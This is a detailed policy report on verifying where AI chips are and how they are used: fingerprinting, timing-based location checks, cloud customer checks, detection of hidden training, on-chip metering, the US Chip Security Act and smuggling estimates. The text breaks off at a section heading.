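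Their test starts a race inside the GPU. Its many processing units try to add one to a shared counter, and the program records the order in which they succeed. That order depends partly on the physical chip. Before a sale, the manufacturer would run the race many times, each with a different random starting number, or seed, and store the results. Later, a landmark would send the chip one of those seeds, and the chip would run the race again. Each seed produces a different pattern, so the chip couldn't reuse an answer from an earlier seed.

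Tee and Happel tried this on 24 rented Nvidia H200 chips, with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each chip, or 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs as the stored record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They identified the right chip from a single run 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). When they took the better match of two runs, they identified every chip correctly (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

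Picking one chip out of 24 is much easier than picking one out of a million. Even if the single-run accuracy held at that scale, a million checks would produce 12,000 wrong answers. Tee and Happel also haven't yet shown that the patterns survive transport, restarts, ageing and temperature changes.

Speed is another problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the landmark has to subtract from the total to find the travel time. An uncertainty of 10 milliseconds in the running time, about a third of 1%, would make the distance uncertain by 1,000 kilometres. A usable fingerprint would have to run much faster or take almost exactly the same time on every run.

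Alpay and Alpay use a different fingerprint, based on how long each part of the GPU takes to reach different areas of memory. It barely changed during six hours at full load, which is an encouraging sign of stability. The method told chips apart with 100% success, but the test compared only two chips, which were different models. They acknowledge that this does not prove the method could separate two chips of the same model. An operator could not easily pass off a V100, H200 or B200 as one of the others, however, because their memory layouts are visibly different.

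Fingerprinting is still laboratory work. For the next few years, location checks would depend on the keys that chips already have.

### CSET's assessment

In September 2026, CSET published the fullest comparison of methods, which requires a location check to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author, explained the results to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). The comparison covered physical, mail and video inspections, inventory software, and three kinds of geolocation: GPS, network-based methods and timing, which CSET calls ping-based location verification. Only timing and physical inspections met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

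This is harsher than the comparison IAPS published a month earlier. IAPS gives its highest effectiveness rating to timing, on-site inspections and random return requests, in which owners send selected chips to an embassy. CSET excludes inspections by mail as insufficiently secure. Both organisations would run timing checks continuously and send inspectors when the results looked odd.

CSET simulated more than ten million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would find for the money spent. Inspections never found more than timing checks did, partly because each extra inspection needs more staff time, while the same landmarks can check a growing number of chips. The result is strong evidence about relative cost within the range of assumptions that CSET tried, but weaker evidence about how many smugglers either method would catch, because nobody has yet observed how smugglers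 respond to timing checks.

Feldgoise told Tavenner that the expense of evading timing checks could deter some smuggling, but that it is impossible to know how much. Because of the shortcomings it warns of, CSET does not urge legislators to build the system, but recommends a way to build it if they want one.

Under that design, BIS would at first let companies choose their own method, provided it met the four criteria. After a trial period, BIS could require the best method or keep the choice open. A single body would be responsible for knowing where every chip ought to be and reporting any that was elsewhere, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. If responsibility passed to each new owner instead, a smuggler could be responsible for reporting chips it had diverted itself.

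CSET proposes that an independent operator, certified by BIS, run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results. Fleet Intelligence does not meet that standard because its timing depends on Nvidia's servers, so Nvidia would be checking on its own customers.

### From under $1 million to $12.5 million a year

CSET calls the cost of a timing system "feasible but non-trivial". Brass and Aarne were more optimistic in 2024, when they estimated that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. Over three years, the two estimates compare like this:

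| | 2024 estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark servers | "Several dozen" at most (36 assumed here) | 100 to 500 |
| Set-up cost per server | $1,500 to $3,000 | Not separate |
| Annual cost per server | $2,000 to $6,500 | About $25,000 |
| Total over three years | $270,000 to $810,000 | $7.5 million to $37.5 million |

The later total is between about 9 and 140 times the earlier one. Part of the difference comes from the number of landmarks. Brass and Aarne wanted the smallest network that could show a chip was outside China, Russia and other restricted countries. Locating a chip to within 100 kilometres takes far more landmarks, judging by the studies that used 80 in Europe and 450 in the United States.

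The price per server accounts for the rest. Brass and Aarne allowed for ordinary machines, data-centre fees and maintenance, and called their figures "extremely tentative". A landmark that has to produce evidence for a government would probably need better security, better connections and more staff. Their unit costs also leave out the investigators who follow up alerts.

Even the higher estimate is small compared with the value of the chips. At $12.5 million a year, a system covering a million chips would cost $12.50 per chip each year, while an H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025. The total is also close to the $12 million a year that CNAS estimated for inspecting a sample from ten million chips. Following up on alerts may be the most expensive part of a timing system, since someone still has to visit the building.

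### Chips that do not answer

IAPS notes that timing reveals little while chips are being shipped or stored, which is when many of them change hands, because a chip in a crate cannot reply. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies that wanted to close this gap used to have employees accompany a batch from the factory to its destination and account for every sealed crate. That is far too expensive for millions of chips. A timing system would normally reveal a diversion only when a chip failed to report on time from its intended destination.

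Offline sites are a more lasting problem. A chip that doesn't respond might be in a hidden data centre, or it might be broken, in storage or behind a badly configured firewall. At the repair rate that IAPS cites, about 4,500 out of a million chips would stop responding each year for innocent reasons. Investigators could handle that number if owners reported repairs and resales promptly, so the method works much better with a registry.

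Regulators could also penalize a failure to respond. The implementation outline suggests that chips might slow down or stop working after failed checks, but only once thorough testing has shown the system to be accurate and secure. Until then, a network fault could shut down a law-abiding customer's chips. The rule would not affect chips that smugglers already have, because they would be unlikely to install the new firmware.

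Governments are the most capable opponents, and Brass and Aarne do not expect timing to catch them every time. They think it would deter ordinary companies and probably most covert smugglers, and would make evasion by states more expensive and occasionally expose it. They compare it to a spam filter, which is worth having even though some spam gets through. That standard is reasonable for export enforcement, where each lead is useful, but too low for a treaty whose parties need to know that a rival has not hidden a large cluster.

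Even a perfect location check would not show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Its replies to a location check would take the same time in either case. This example still holds, although the article's claim that real-time tracking is infeasible at scale looks weaker since Nvidia released its own software.

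## How could regulators learn who uses large amounts of compute, and for what?

A location check cannot show who is renting a GPU in Singapore, and a chip registry would list only the cloud company that owns it. That company knows who pays the bill. To find out more, a regulator could require cloud companies to identify their customers, require developers to report their largest projects, or look for physical signs of what the chips are doing. Each option intrudes more on a company's business than the one before it.

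### Checking the customer

Cloud companies already collect much of the information a regulator would want. For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues interviewed six of these companies and studied their privacy policies to find out what the companies can see.

| Information | Examples | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes, much of it |
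| Billing | Type of hardware, hours of use | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster activity | Power use, traffic between machines | Partly, by changing how the job runs, which probably slows it |
| Activity of each machine | How busy its processors and memory are | Partly, at a similar cost |
| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | Providers do not normally collect this |

Providers would not inspect the prompts people send to a model on rented chips. Some sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to do so.

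*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes identity checks that need only customer details and billing records. The checks would apply to anyone buying about as much compute as it took to train GPT-4, a leading model of the time. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can convert a customer's bill into FLOP. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed, for example, takes about 7 million chip-hours to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers would have to complete the checks before selling more compute to a customer approaching the threshold.

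The checks resemble those banks run on their customers. A company seeking compute would give the provider proof of incorporation and a list of its directors. It would name its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it, and give their nationality, home address and identity number. It would also explain in general terms what the compute was for. The provider would then watch for usage that did not match this explanation, such as signs of training by a customer that had said it would only run a finished model. The provider would also report high-risk customers to the government, for instance those with unclear funding or directors tied to a country of concern.

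Egan and Heim see an advantage here over export controls, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip. But they also expect customers to try structuring, a trick from banking. When US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, people made smaller deposits to avoid the reports. A developer could similarly spread its work over several accounts or cloud companies. To notice this, competing providers would have to share customer information, which US antitrust law may restrict.

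Banking also shows that such duties can be costly and easy to ignore. US financial firms spent an estimated $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in 2022. Regulators did not enforce the reporting law for over a decade after it took effect, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Egan and Heim expect a compute scheme to cost much less because it would affect only a handful of customers. Keeping that number small would depend on governments raising the threshold as large training runs become more common.

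In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. No final rule appears to have followed. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for such checks. As of July 2026, according to IAPS, US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access to chips. The Commerce Department can attach conditions about cloud use to a chip export licence. Americans may also need a licence to help train a model for an organisation based in a country under a US arms embargo if they know the model will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

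IAPS also suggests compute provisioning audits, in case BIS limits how much compute foreign cloud companies may sell to certain customers. Twice a year, the cloud company would report each customer's total FLOP, calculated from its logs and checked against the hours it had billed. If it could not measure what share of their top speed the chips had reached, it would estimate this from power consumption or assume a standard figure. The assumed figure can determine whether a customer appears to exceed the limit. A customer that rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days uses slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of top speed, but only about 8 × 10²⁴ at 30%.

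The total also does not show whether the customer trained one large model, trained several small ones, or only ran a finished model. Heim, Fist and colleagues explain that the total is an upper limit on the size of any single job. An auditor could compare the customer's stated purpose with its line of business and ask, for example, why a small biology laboratory needs so much compute. IAPS rates the effectiveness of this check as low, because a sophisticated buyer can set up a front company in a business that would plausibly need the chips.

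### Reports from developers

A government can ask the developer directly instead of inferring a customer's activities from bills. Executive Order 14110 did this from October 2023 until its revocation. Developers had to report each training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, along with their cybersecurity and risk-management practices, but they did not have to hand over the model itself. Ansari notes that the order also covered clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s with internal links faster than 100 gigabits a second.

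The number of chips in such a cluster depends on the precision of the arithmetic, because chips work faster with shorter numbers. Nvidia gives the H100's top speed as about 989 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, without counting a shortcut that skips zeros. On that basis the threshold is

10²⁰ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 chips

The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so about 50,500 chips would be enough. A rule that does not specify the precision therefore leaves room to dispute the number of chips needed by a factor of two.

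At 40% of its 16-bit speed, a cluster at the threshold could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. But the 20,000-chip cluster from the earlier example, which is far below the threshold, could do the same in under five months. A government that wants to know about every run of this size therefore needs the training threshold as well. The cluster threshold is useful because it can alert officials before training starts.

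The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is ten times lower, and the same 20,000 chips would reach it in about two weeks. Developers of models above it must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

Developers report these figures themselves. Heim, Fist and colleagues suggest using cloud companies to check them, much as tax authorities audit selected returns. If an impressive new model appeared and nobody had reported training it, the regulator could ask cloud companies whether any customer had bought enough compute to do so. This does not work for developers such as Google that train on their own chips, because they have no outside provider to ask. Egan and Heim raise the possibility of requiring large technology companies to keep similar records of their internal use, but a company could falsify those too to hide a training run.

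### Signs of training

Training and inference put different physical demands on a chip. To answer a question, a model passes the text forward through its network once. In training, software also works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text uses roughly three times as much energy as processing it. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeat this cycle together, and the data centre's power use rises and falls about once a second.

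Software that recognises such patterns is called a workload classifier. Supporters of compute monitoring often cite the 95% accuracy that Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) report in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*. Their data, from a supercomputer at MIT, covered each GPU's power use, temperature, memory and activity during 3,430 jobs. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) report that the research team ran and labelled these jobs itself, using 26 types of neural network on V100 chips, which are now several generations old.

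Every job in the collection was AI training, and the classifier only had to identify which type of network was running. Ansari nonetheless cites the result as 95% accuracy at identifying AI training. The test didn't measure how often a classifier would mistake a weather simulation for training, and nobody in it was trying to hide anything. Heim, Fist and colleagues add that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error could lead a provider to report an innocent customer to the government.

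In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to detect training from nine standard Nvidia GPU counters, including power, temperature and memory use, read once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training.

They then spent five rounds devising disguises and retraining the classifier to detect them. In the last round, the evader could study the classifier's inner workings and hid up to 94% of its training. After retraining, the classifier caught all the disguises it had seen but only 43% to 87% of those it had not. When training was spread over several GPUs, it caught at least 99.6%, even with unfamiliar disguises. This is encouraging for detecting large runs, although the biggest test used eight GPUs and leading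 developers use tens of thousands.

The counters don't reveal code, training data or prompts, but the chip's operator controls the software that reads them. A cloud company can rely on them to monitor a tenant, but a regulator monitoring the cloud company would need protected counters that send signed readings. Otherwise, the company could replay old data from a permitted job.

An outside sensor avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200. From five-second recordings, they could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart 97% of the time. They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. A detector trained on other disguises caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth disguise mixed brief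 updates to a small set of weights with ordinary inference. The detector caught it 48% to 88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time after the researchers added a rule to detect the short dip in power during an update. They designed that rule for this disguise, so the improved result is weaker evidence that the detector would catch untried ones.

A sensitive probe may also pick up more than a regulator needs. Gargiulo and Kulp cite other researchers who have used physical signals from chips to recover a model's weights and even text from its users. Their own detector worked almost as well with 1/256 as many measurements, so a regulator could limit what it records.

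Putting a probe on every chip would be impractical in a large data centre. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) instead proposes a single meter on the building's power supply, which takes at least two readings a second and tracks the rhythm of training in the power draw as it drifts. In simulations it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with false alarms 1% of the time. The best disguise, varying the work in each training step by extreme amounts, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, training this way took 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute to reach the same result.

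In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that identifying a chip's work from signals such as power use would probably be difficult if a government was trying to hide it. Newer results suggest that hiding it also takes substantial resources, but they are not conclusive. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and their meter would react to other work with a similar rhythm and miss training that does not follow a regular cycle. None of these methods can show what a model is for, because training a medical model and training a weapons model could produce the same power curve.

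### Counting inside the chip

On-chip metering would give a regulator a count of the operations each chip performs, without relying on the owner's figures. Ansari compares three designs.

The cheapest method uses the performance counters already in H100s, which record floating-point operations (FLOP) and traffic to other chips. Nvidia built these counters to find faults, and an owner who controls the firmware could interfere with them.

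Another design builds thousands of small security circuits into the chip. Each circuit has an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the circuit stops part of the chip unless an authority has issued a new licence. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would add only 0.5% to the H100's 80 billion transistors. But the circuits would be spread across the chip, so no single enclosure could protect them.

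The third design places a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip, inside a case that detects tampering. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through the guarantee processor. Nobody has yet established how much this would slow the chip.

Each design has to add up the counts from all the chips in a training run. A developer might also do part of the training on unmetered chips and bring in the results disguised as ordinary data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes logging the amount of all incoming data together with a hash, a short code that identifies the data without revealing it. A log covering a million separate sources would take only about 30 megabytes.

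A regulator would receive only the count, not the code, training data or prompts. But the guarantee processor would handle all data entering or leaving the chip, so owners would have to trust it with their secrets. Ansari reports that the processor's designers recommend open-source components, which outsiders can inspect. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still lists leaks of trade secrets and tampering by skilled states among the problems that need more research.

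Ansari found no working prototype of an on-chip meter built for regulators, and based on the development times mentioned earlier, widespread use would be five and a half to eight years away. But Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Ansari would start with the existing counters in countries where companies cooperate, and keep the guarantee processor for treaties, where the owner of the chips may be a rival government.

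## Which chip-tracking rules exist or are before legislators?

On-chip meters are years away, so current rules depend mostly on paperwork. As of 9 December 2026, no US law required location verification for exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act would add that requirement. Negotiators had included the Act in the final text of the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

### What binds sellers and buyers today

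An exporter needs a licence from BIS to send advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The licence names the buyer and the destination, and the exporter has to keep its records for five years. In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on China. It had presumed that it would refuse licence applications, but it now considers applications for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, and exporters have to show that the buyer has adequate security procedures. That was still the policy in December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

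The closest thing to a chip registry in current US rules is a programme BIS set up in 2024 for trusted data centres abroad. An operator that BIS approves as a Data Center Validated End User can receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, it must keep records of what it receives, report to BIS and let US officials inspect the site. The programme is voluntary, so smugglers can avoid it by not applying.

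Outside the United States, Malaysia's permit rule is the closest to chip tracking. Since July 2025, anyone exporting American AI chips from Malaysia or shipping them through it has had to get a permit and give the authorities 30 days' notice. The rule applies when chips leave the country and does not track them once they are installed. It was already in force when Gigabyte shipped the server that reporters later found in Shanghai. The European and British schemes that Ansari reviewed do not track individual chips.

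### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the act in May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, as co-lead. Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026 with bipartisan support. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) says the indictment gave the bill new urgency.

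On 28 June Huizenga offered a revised version of the Chip Security Act as an amendment to the defence bill (US House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It differs in only a few phrases from the passages of the committee's text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). One of those changes weakens the duty to report diversion.

The June amendment covers chips and computers that already fall under the main export-control categories for advanced computing, if they were designed or marketed for data centres. It leaves out gaming cards, ordinary central processors and chips that mainly route network traffic. It does not direct Commerce to apply the security requirements to chips inside the United States, or to companies that only manufacture chips, such as TSMC.

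The main requirement applies when somebody exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it appears not to cover chips already in foreign data centres unless an owner sells or moves them again.

**Permitted mechanisms.** Each covered chip would need a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks on whether anyone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern". That means a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Commerce Department names. The amendment lists several acceptable mechanisms:

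- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, or another entity that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- ping-based checks, which time a chip's reply to a landmark server;
- any other method that Commerce believes can show with significant confidence that the chip has not been diverted.

The "attestations" in the bill are written assurances from companies, not the cryptographic replies that chips send. They suit American cloud companies with overseas data centres, because the company must keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

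Commerce would decide which mechanisms to require and could set different ones for different regions or companies. The mechanisms would have to follow the recommendations in its report to Congress and use techniques that were feasible when the act became law. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require a location check that needs new hardware. A secretary who preferred audits could therefore comply without requiring a remote location check.

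If the president signed this version at the end of December 2026, Commerce's report to Congress would be due by late July 2027 and its draft regulations by late September. The final rule and the requirement would be due at the end of December 2027. Commerce would then have until the end of 2028 to study stronger mechanisms and another two years in which it could require them. Since AI chips stay competitive for only a few years, some chips exported under the first rule would be outdated before a stronger one took effect.

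The original bill required licence holders to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The committee's text sets a lower threshold in one respect, because companies would have to report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time to investigate or repair the fault. A chip that stopped responding could therefore lead to a report even without evidence of smuggling.

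In another respect the newer test is narrower, because it covers only diversion to a destination of concern. If an unapproved buyer acquired a server within Malaysia, the 2025 wording would have required a report, but the 2026 wording might not. The June amendment also says the final rule "may" include a reporting duty, whereas the committee's version said it "includes" one. Without that duty, a company could run regular checks and not report a suspicious result.

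**Kill switches and geofencing.** A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing would stop it from working outside an approved area. The June amendment says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that would meaningfully undermine the chip's cybersecurity.

This clause only makes clear that the act does not order Commerce to require kill switches, backdoors or spyware. It doesn't stop a chip designer from adding them, and a neighbouring clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers. Supporters overstate the clause when they treat it as a ban on these features, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* does after quoting it in a rebuttal of industry objections.

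**The registry would be optional.** Commerce "may" record each covered chip's location and current user, and may require anyone from the designer to the distributor to supply the information. This power extends to chips already exported. It would allow a government registry of exported AI chips without further legislation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that location data would stay with companies unless they had a problem to report, but the registry clause has no such limit. Rehman, by contrast, argues that the record should be compulsory because it would help with enforcement now and with checking a treaty later.

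Commerce could also waive the act's requirements, but only if it found that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other powers could not deal with competition from untracked foreign chips. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

### How the bill changed after May 2025

The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) was shorter and stricter.

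| | Original bill, May 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 | Defence-bill amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms required | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| What counts | Mechanisms that verify location | Audits, ping-based checks or other options | Audits, company statements, ping-based checks or other options |
| Reports to BIS | Compulsory | Compulsory | Commerce decides |
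| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| If the study supports them | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |
| Record of chips and users | Optional | Optional | Optional |

The original bill also told Commerce to study how to verify what work a chip was doing and how to alter how chips functioned once smugglers had acquired them. Critics focused on the second. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that attackers could use such a mechanism to disable chips, or to read location data from chips in sensitive American systems. The June amendment drops both items, though Commerce could still examine any other method of preventing unauthorised use. Although the act is aimed at chips abroad, a firmware flaw could also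 affect American data centres if Nvidia shipped the same firmware everywhere.

Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), lengthened the deadlines. Earlier drafts show that much of the softening happened in the summer of 2025. *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (US House of Representatives, July 2025) already allowed audits and certifications, and *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (US House of Representatives, August 2025) already gave Commerce a year. The SIA's best-known public objection came in March 2026, too late to explain those changes, although companies may well have lobbied privately before then.

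Rehman also criticises the word "periodic", because an owner who knows when auditors are coming can bring back missing servers or remove incriminating ones beforehand. The word allows unannounced audits but doesn't require them, and nuclear inspectors use both scheduled and unannounced visits. Rehman admits to having no legal experience, but the practical point is sound because the sampling calculations behind inspection schemes assume that the owner can't predict which chips inspectors will choose. Commerce could fix this in its regulations by requiring random or short-notice audits.

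### Three bills inside the defence bill

Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than half a century, so legislators often attach measures to it that might not pass alone. In July 2026, they moved to add three measures on chips. Beijing called these measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

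The Chip Security Act deals with where chips go after an approved sale. The AI Overwatch Act concerns which sales the government can approve, and would block exports of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment and would press American allies to sell less of it to China.

By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The chip measures still needed the support of Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He endorsed them on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal describes his endorsement as the last approval the package needed.

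Five days later a senior House Republican released the final text. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill requires businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote that week. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the bill includes all three acts. Neither report says which clauses of the June amendment survived. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld, says the negotiators softened the MATCH Act, so they may also have changed the tracking rules.

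McGuire also says the bill would make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips. That would address a gap in the Chip Security Act, whose checks cover where a chip is but not who rents it.

### The arguments and the lobbying

The bill's sponsors say that tracking would let the United States sell more chips abroad. The 2025 version predicted "streamlined and larger shipments" to partners once Washington could detect smuggling. Under the June amendment, Commerce would recommend where it could loosen export controls for chips with security mechanisms, but it would not have to loosen any. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, gave a military reason for the bill in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), saying that if American companies export advanced chips, the country needs confidence that the Chinese army will not get them.

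The SIA, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Other trade groups argued that companies should first validate the technology globally, and that many data centres have no outside connection that a chip could use to respond. They also expected the rules to make American chips less competitive. This is plausible, because buyers who distrust tracked chips could turn to other suppliers.

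The bill allows audits and company statements, which addresses the objection about disconnected sites. The demand for global validation is harder to meet. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls it a Catch-22, since nobody can test a system globally without deploying it. A pilot in a few countries would be a reasonable compromise, and the bill would permit one because it lets mechanisms vary by region.

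Nvidia's public slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In private, the company seems to have been less worried about feasibility. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had responded to technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster has an interest in the story as a co-sponsor of the bill, but the account is consistent with Nvidia's release of Fleet Intelligence and with a statement that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund attributes to Nvidia, that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop".

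The SIA could still be partly right, because a feature that Nvidia can build may yet prove unreliable in everyday use.

Start-ups such as Lucid Computing, which sell location verification for AI chips, would gain customers from a legal mandate.

In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, led the effort that removed a related measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defence bill. The act would have given American buyers priority over buyers in China for advanced chips. Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration in September 2026 to remove or soften the new chip provisions. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that corporate profit could override national security.

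This time the lobbying failed to keep the measures out. They gained support after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions in Congress about smuggling and a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. US officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies this, and Huang denies sharing sensitive information.

Foster already plans a stricter bill for 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and a system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. That comes close to the kill switch that the present bill, by its own terms, does not require, and it gives opponents a reason to see location checks as a first step toward stricter controls.

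## Would tracking chips stop smuggling and misuse?

Supporters of the Chip Security Act believe that chips are smuggled on a large scale and that tracking would expose much of it. The first claim is now fairly well established, but the only evidence for the second comes from demonstrations, simulations, and past cases where we can ask what tracking would have revealed.

### How many chips have reached China?

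In 2023 CNAS guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or at most a few thousand. It thought a concerted effort could raise this to tens of thousands a year. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. The paper ran many simulations of two smuggling routes, varying the number of front companies and the size of their orders. On one route, shell companies buy small lots from resellers. On the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies that buy in bulk and send some of the chips on to China.

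Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many AI chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The first adds up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, then adjusts the total down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each probably handles. The methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts a faster chip as more than one H100. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

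In physical chips, the estimates compare as follows. Epoch AI also reports one by the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Source | Year of smuggling | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2023 | 2023 | Hundreds | Up to the low thousands |
| CNAS, 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| ChinaTalk, 2025 | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000 to 388,000 |
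| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |

The agreement among the later figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model. Epoch AI's result also depends heavily on the share of smuggling it assumes is discovered. It uses about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows anything from 10% to 80%. For the same known cases, the estimated total is eight times larger at 10% than at 80%.

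Two cases, involving Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for more than four-fifths of the chips on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. The Megaspeed figure is in dispute, so Epoch AI sets it to zero in some simulations.

Customs data offer a separate check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have good reason to misdescribe servers leaving Malaysia, but less reason to misdescribe them on arrival in China, where selling controlled chips is legal. Trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is large.

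Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI compute but roughly a third of China's. For assessing export controls, the share of China's compute matters more than the global share, which is relevant to Nvidia's sales.

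### What Huang now concedes

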